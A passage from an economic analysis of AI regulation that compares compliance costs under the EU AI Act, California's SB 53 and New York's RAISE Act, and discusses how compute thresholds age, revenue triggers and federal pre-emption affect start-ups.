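If the 2021 estimates are roughly right, 17 per cent is too low for many start-ups and too high for many established firms. A start-up that spent €170,000 developing one system and has no quality management system would pay at least €29,277 for the AI system's compliance and €193,000 to set up quality management. The total, about €222,000, is 131 per cent of the development cost, before yearly upkeep. A manufacturer of medical devices must already have a quality management system, so it would mainly pay to extend it.

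A company with many products also spreads the cost across them. For a company with ten systems, the same €193,000 comes to €19,300 per system. This is a simple example of the fixed-cost mechanism, although the numbers are forecasts. The simpler quality management system could therefore be the most valuable relief in the Omnibus. If it halved the set-up cost, the start-up would save €96,500, but the actual saving depends on guidelines that the Commission has to write.

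### The cost of training a large model

For the largest developers, compliance costs are small next to the cost of computation. In practice, an Nvidia H100 chip can perform about 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second in training. A run of 10²⁵ FLOP therefore takes about 7 million chip-hours and costs roughly $14 million at a rental price of $2 per chip-hour. Nobody has published a reliable estimate of the cost of the duties on systemic-risk models, so the figure in the table is an assumed $9 million a year, for a compliance team of 30 people at $300,000 each.

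| Training run | Cost of computation | Compliance team as a share |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ FLOP | $14 million | 65% |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | $139 million | 6.5% |
| 10²⁷ FLOP | $1.4 billion | 0.65% |

These shares exaggerate the burden, because developers also pay for researchers, data and failed experiments. A small developer could probably also manage with a smaller team, and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models allows small firms to use simpler methods. Still, a developer just above the EU's threshold carries a much heavier relative burden than the leaders. A start-up planning a training run of 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP might sensibly stop at 0.9 × 10²⁵ to stay below the threshold.

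### How a compute threshold ages

A fixed threshold covers more developers as computation gets cheaper. If the price falls by 30 per cent a year, the $14 million run will cost $2.3 million after five years, and the same compliance team would cost almost four times as much as the run. The unchanged law would then burden firms that its drafters never had in mind. This is an unusually clear example of the fixity claim because the only cause is the falling price of computation.

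By June 2025, the research group Epoch AI had identified just over 30 models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Iyngkarran Kumar and Sam Manning (2025) forecast 103 to 306 such models by the end of 2028, including 45 to 148 above 10²⁶ FLOP. These figures count models rather than companies, so some of the growth will come from new versions by the same few developers.

Better algorithms also let capable models stay below the threshold. Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that algorithmic progress halves the computation needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. At that rate, a result that needed 10²⁵ FLOP would need a sixteenth as much after 32 months. In an early example, the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model with roughly 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a third of the EU's threshold. R1, the reasoning model it built on V3, came close to OpenAI's o1 on many tests in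 January 2025.

Models like R1 are capable partly because of the computation they use when answering people, which the threshold doesn't count. V3 needs about 7.4 × 10¹⁰ FLOP to produce one token, a piece of a word. If it used 10,000 tokens per answer and gave 100 million answers a day, it would use about 2.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP in a year, about eight times as much as its training used.

An ageing compute threshold burdens some entrants but not others. A start-up that trains an ordinary model with a lot of cheap computation comes under the rule, while one with a more efficient method can compete with the leaders and stay below the threshold. The Commission can designate the efficient model individually, but it has to investigate first. Yew and colleagues cite criticism that companies can game compute thresholds. They also describe ways to comply with the Act's wording while defeating its purpose,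 such as adding a person to a process so that the product may no longer count as an AI system. A company with good lawyers is more likely to find such loopholes.

Kumar and Manning also examined a relative threshold, which would cover models within a factor of ten of the largest training run to date. The number of models covered would stay steady at 14 to 16 a year. Because the threshold rises as the leading developers spend more, a small developer would be less likely to become covered over time, but it could not be sure years ahead where the threshold would be.

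### California and New York

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, but most of its duties apply only if the developer and its affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Those large developers must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, follow it and review it annually. They must also regularly send the state summaries of their risk assessments. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation.

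A smaller developer that trains a model using more than 10²⁶ FLOP has lighter duties. It must publish basic information about a new model and report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone's life is in imminent danger.

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, and later amendments brought it close to California's law. The act uses the same two triggers, takes effect on 1 January 2027 and gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee it.

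| | EU AI Act (systemic risk) | SB 53 | RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10²⁶ FLOP | 10²⁶ FLOP |
| Revenue trigger for main duties | None | $500 million | $500 million |
| Duties apply from | August 2025 | January 2026 | January 2027 |
| Who can change the threshold | Commission | Legislature | Legislature |

A revenue test goes out of date much more slowly than a compute threshold. With inflation of 3 per cent a year, $500 million loses about 14 per cent of its value in five years, while the cost of reaching 10²⁶ FLOP might fall by 83 per cent, from $139 million to about $23 million. Even then, a start-up that spent $23 million on a training run would have only the lighter duties if its revenue was below $500 million. The test also exempts a low-revenue company with a dangerous model from the heavier duties, which is a gap if the aim is to prevent catastrophes.

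SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to recommend every year, starting by 1 January 2027, whether to update the law's definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". Only the legislature can change the definitions, so, as with other mandatory reviews, the old ones stay in place unless it acts.

### Differing state laws and pre-emption

Critics such as Frazier say that differing state AI laws favour large firms because each law adds another fixed cost. The argument is sound for laws that cover firms of every size. Colorado's 2024 law on high-risk AI, as first passed, applied to small developers too, and the legislature later postponed its effective date.

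The argument does not fit SB 53 or the RAISE Act, because a start-up with sales of $2 million has none of the main duties under either. The two laws are also so similar that a large developer can reuse most of its compliance work for one to comply with the other. When states copy each other, complying with a second law can add little cost.

Federal law can override, or pre-empt, state law. In July 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip a budget bill of a ten-year moratorium on enforcing state AI laws. That December, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. In the same executive order, he threatened some states' broadband funding and called for a federal law to replace the states' rules. An executive order cannot repeal a state statute, so pre-emption needs an act of Congress or a court ruling. In 2026 AI companies were still asking for a federal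 ban on separate state rules, one of the requests Teachout opposes.

The effect of federal pre-emption on entrants would depend on which state laws Congress overrode. Overriding laws like Colorado's would relieve small developers, whereas overriding SB 53 would mainly relieve companies with more than $500 million in revenue. A new federal licence could cost entrants more than the state laws it replaced.

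### What has happened so far

There is little evidence yet on how these laws affect entry and exit. The EU's duties on general-purpose models have applied only since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to fine their developers only since August 2026. The EU's high-risk duties, which probably matter most to small firms, do not apply yet. SB 53 is less than a year old.

Mistral, a French company founded in 2023, raised €1.7 billion in September 2025, a month after the EU AI Act's duties on general-purpose models began to apply. Its chief executive had joined a call that summer to postpone parts of the Act. The duties evidently did not deter Mistral's investors, but one company's success does not show how many other start-ups failed to raise money.

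Some companies have withheld products from Europe. Meta's licence for its Llama 4 models, published in April 2025, denied companies based in the EU the right to use them directly. When Meta held back an earlier model in 2024, it blamed Europe's unpredictable regulation, but its main dispute with regulators at the time was over the GDPR and the use of personal data for training. Withholding products may also help local rivals.

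Developers have continued to publish open-weight models. OpenAI released its first open-weight language models since 2019 on 5 August 2025, three days after the EU's duties began. The duties could still have deterred some releases, since the open-source exemption ends at 10²⁵ FLOP and some developers may have kept larger models private.

The high-risk exemption will allow a better test. If the duties are a serious burden, many firms should rush out products in November 2027, and fewer should enter the listed markets in early 2028. Researchers could compare this pattern with launches of AI products for uses not on the list. A rush before the deadline alone would not show that the law prevented any entry, because firms might only have launched planned products early.

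### Law or computing costs?

Computing costs explain the small number of frontier developers much better than law does. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were already among the leaders in 2023, two years before the EU's duties on general-purpose models began. *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (Qian, Mehra and Liu, 2025) repeats an estimate that training a model on the scale of GPT-4 costs over $100 million, more than most organizations can afford. Ben Cottier and colleagues found in 2024 that the cost of the largest training runs had grown about 2.4-fold a year since 2016, and projected that it would exceed $1 billion by 2027. Repealing a law that cost $9 million a year to obey would save a developer less than 1 per cent of the cost of a $1 billion run each year.

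The balance is different for companies some way behind the leaders. The computation needed for a given level of performance keeps getting cheaper, but a compliance team does not. A licence requirement like the one in the MONITOR Act could also delay entry, and cheaper chips do not reduce what a company loses by waiting.

In markets for high-risk applications, computation is a minor obstacle to entry. Qian and colleagues note that fine-tuning, which adapts an existing model with specialized data, needs so little computation that most firms can afford it. A start-up can rent a leading model and build a tool for screening job applicants on it, without training its own. If the 2021 estimates are close, the quality management system could cost such a firm more than the product, and from December 2027 the AI Act may limit entry more than the price of chips does.
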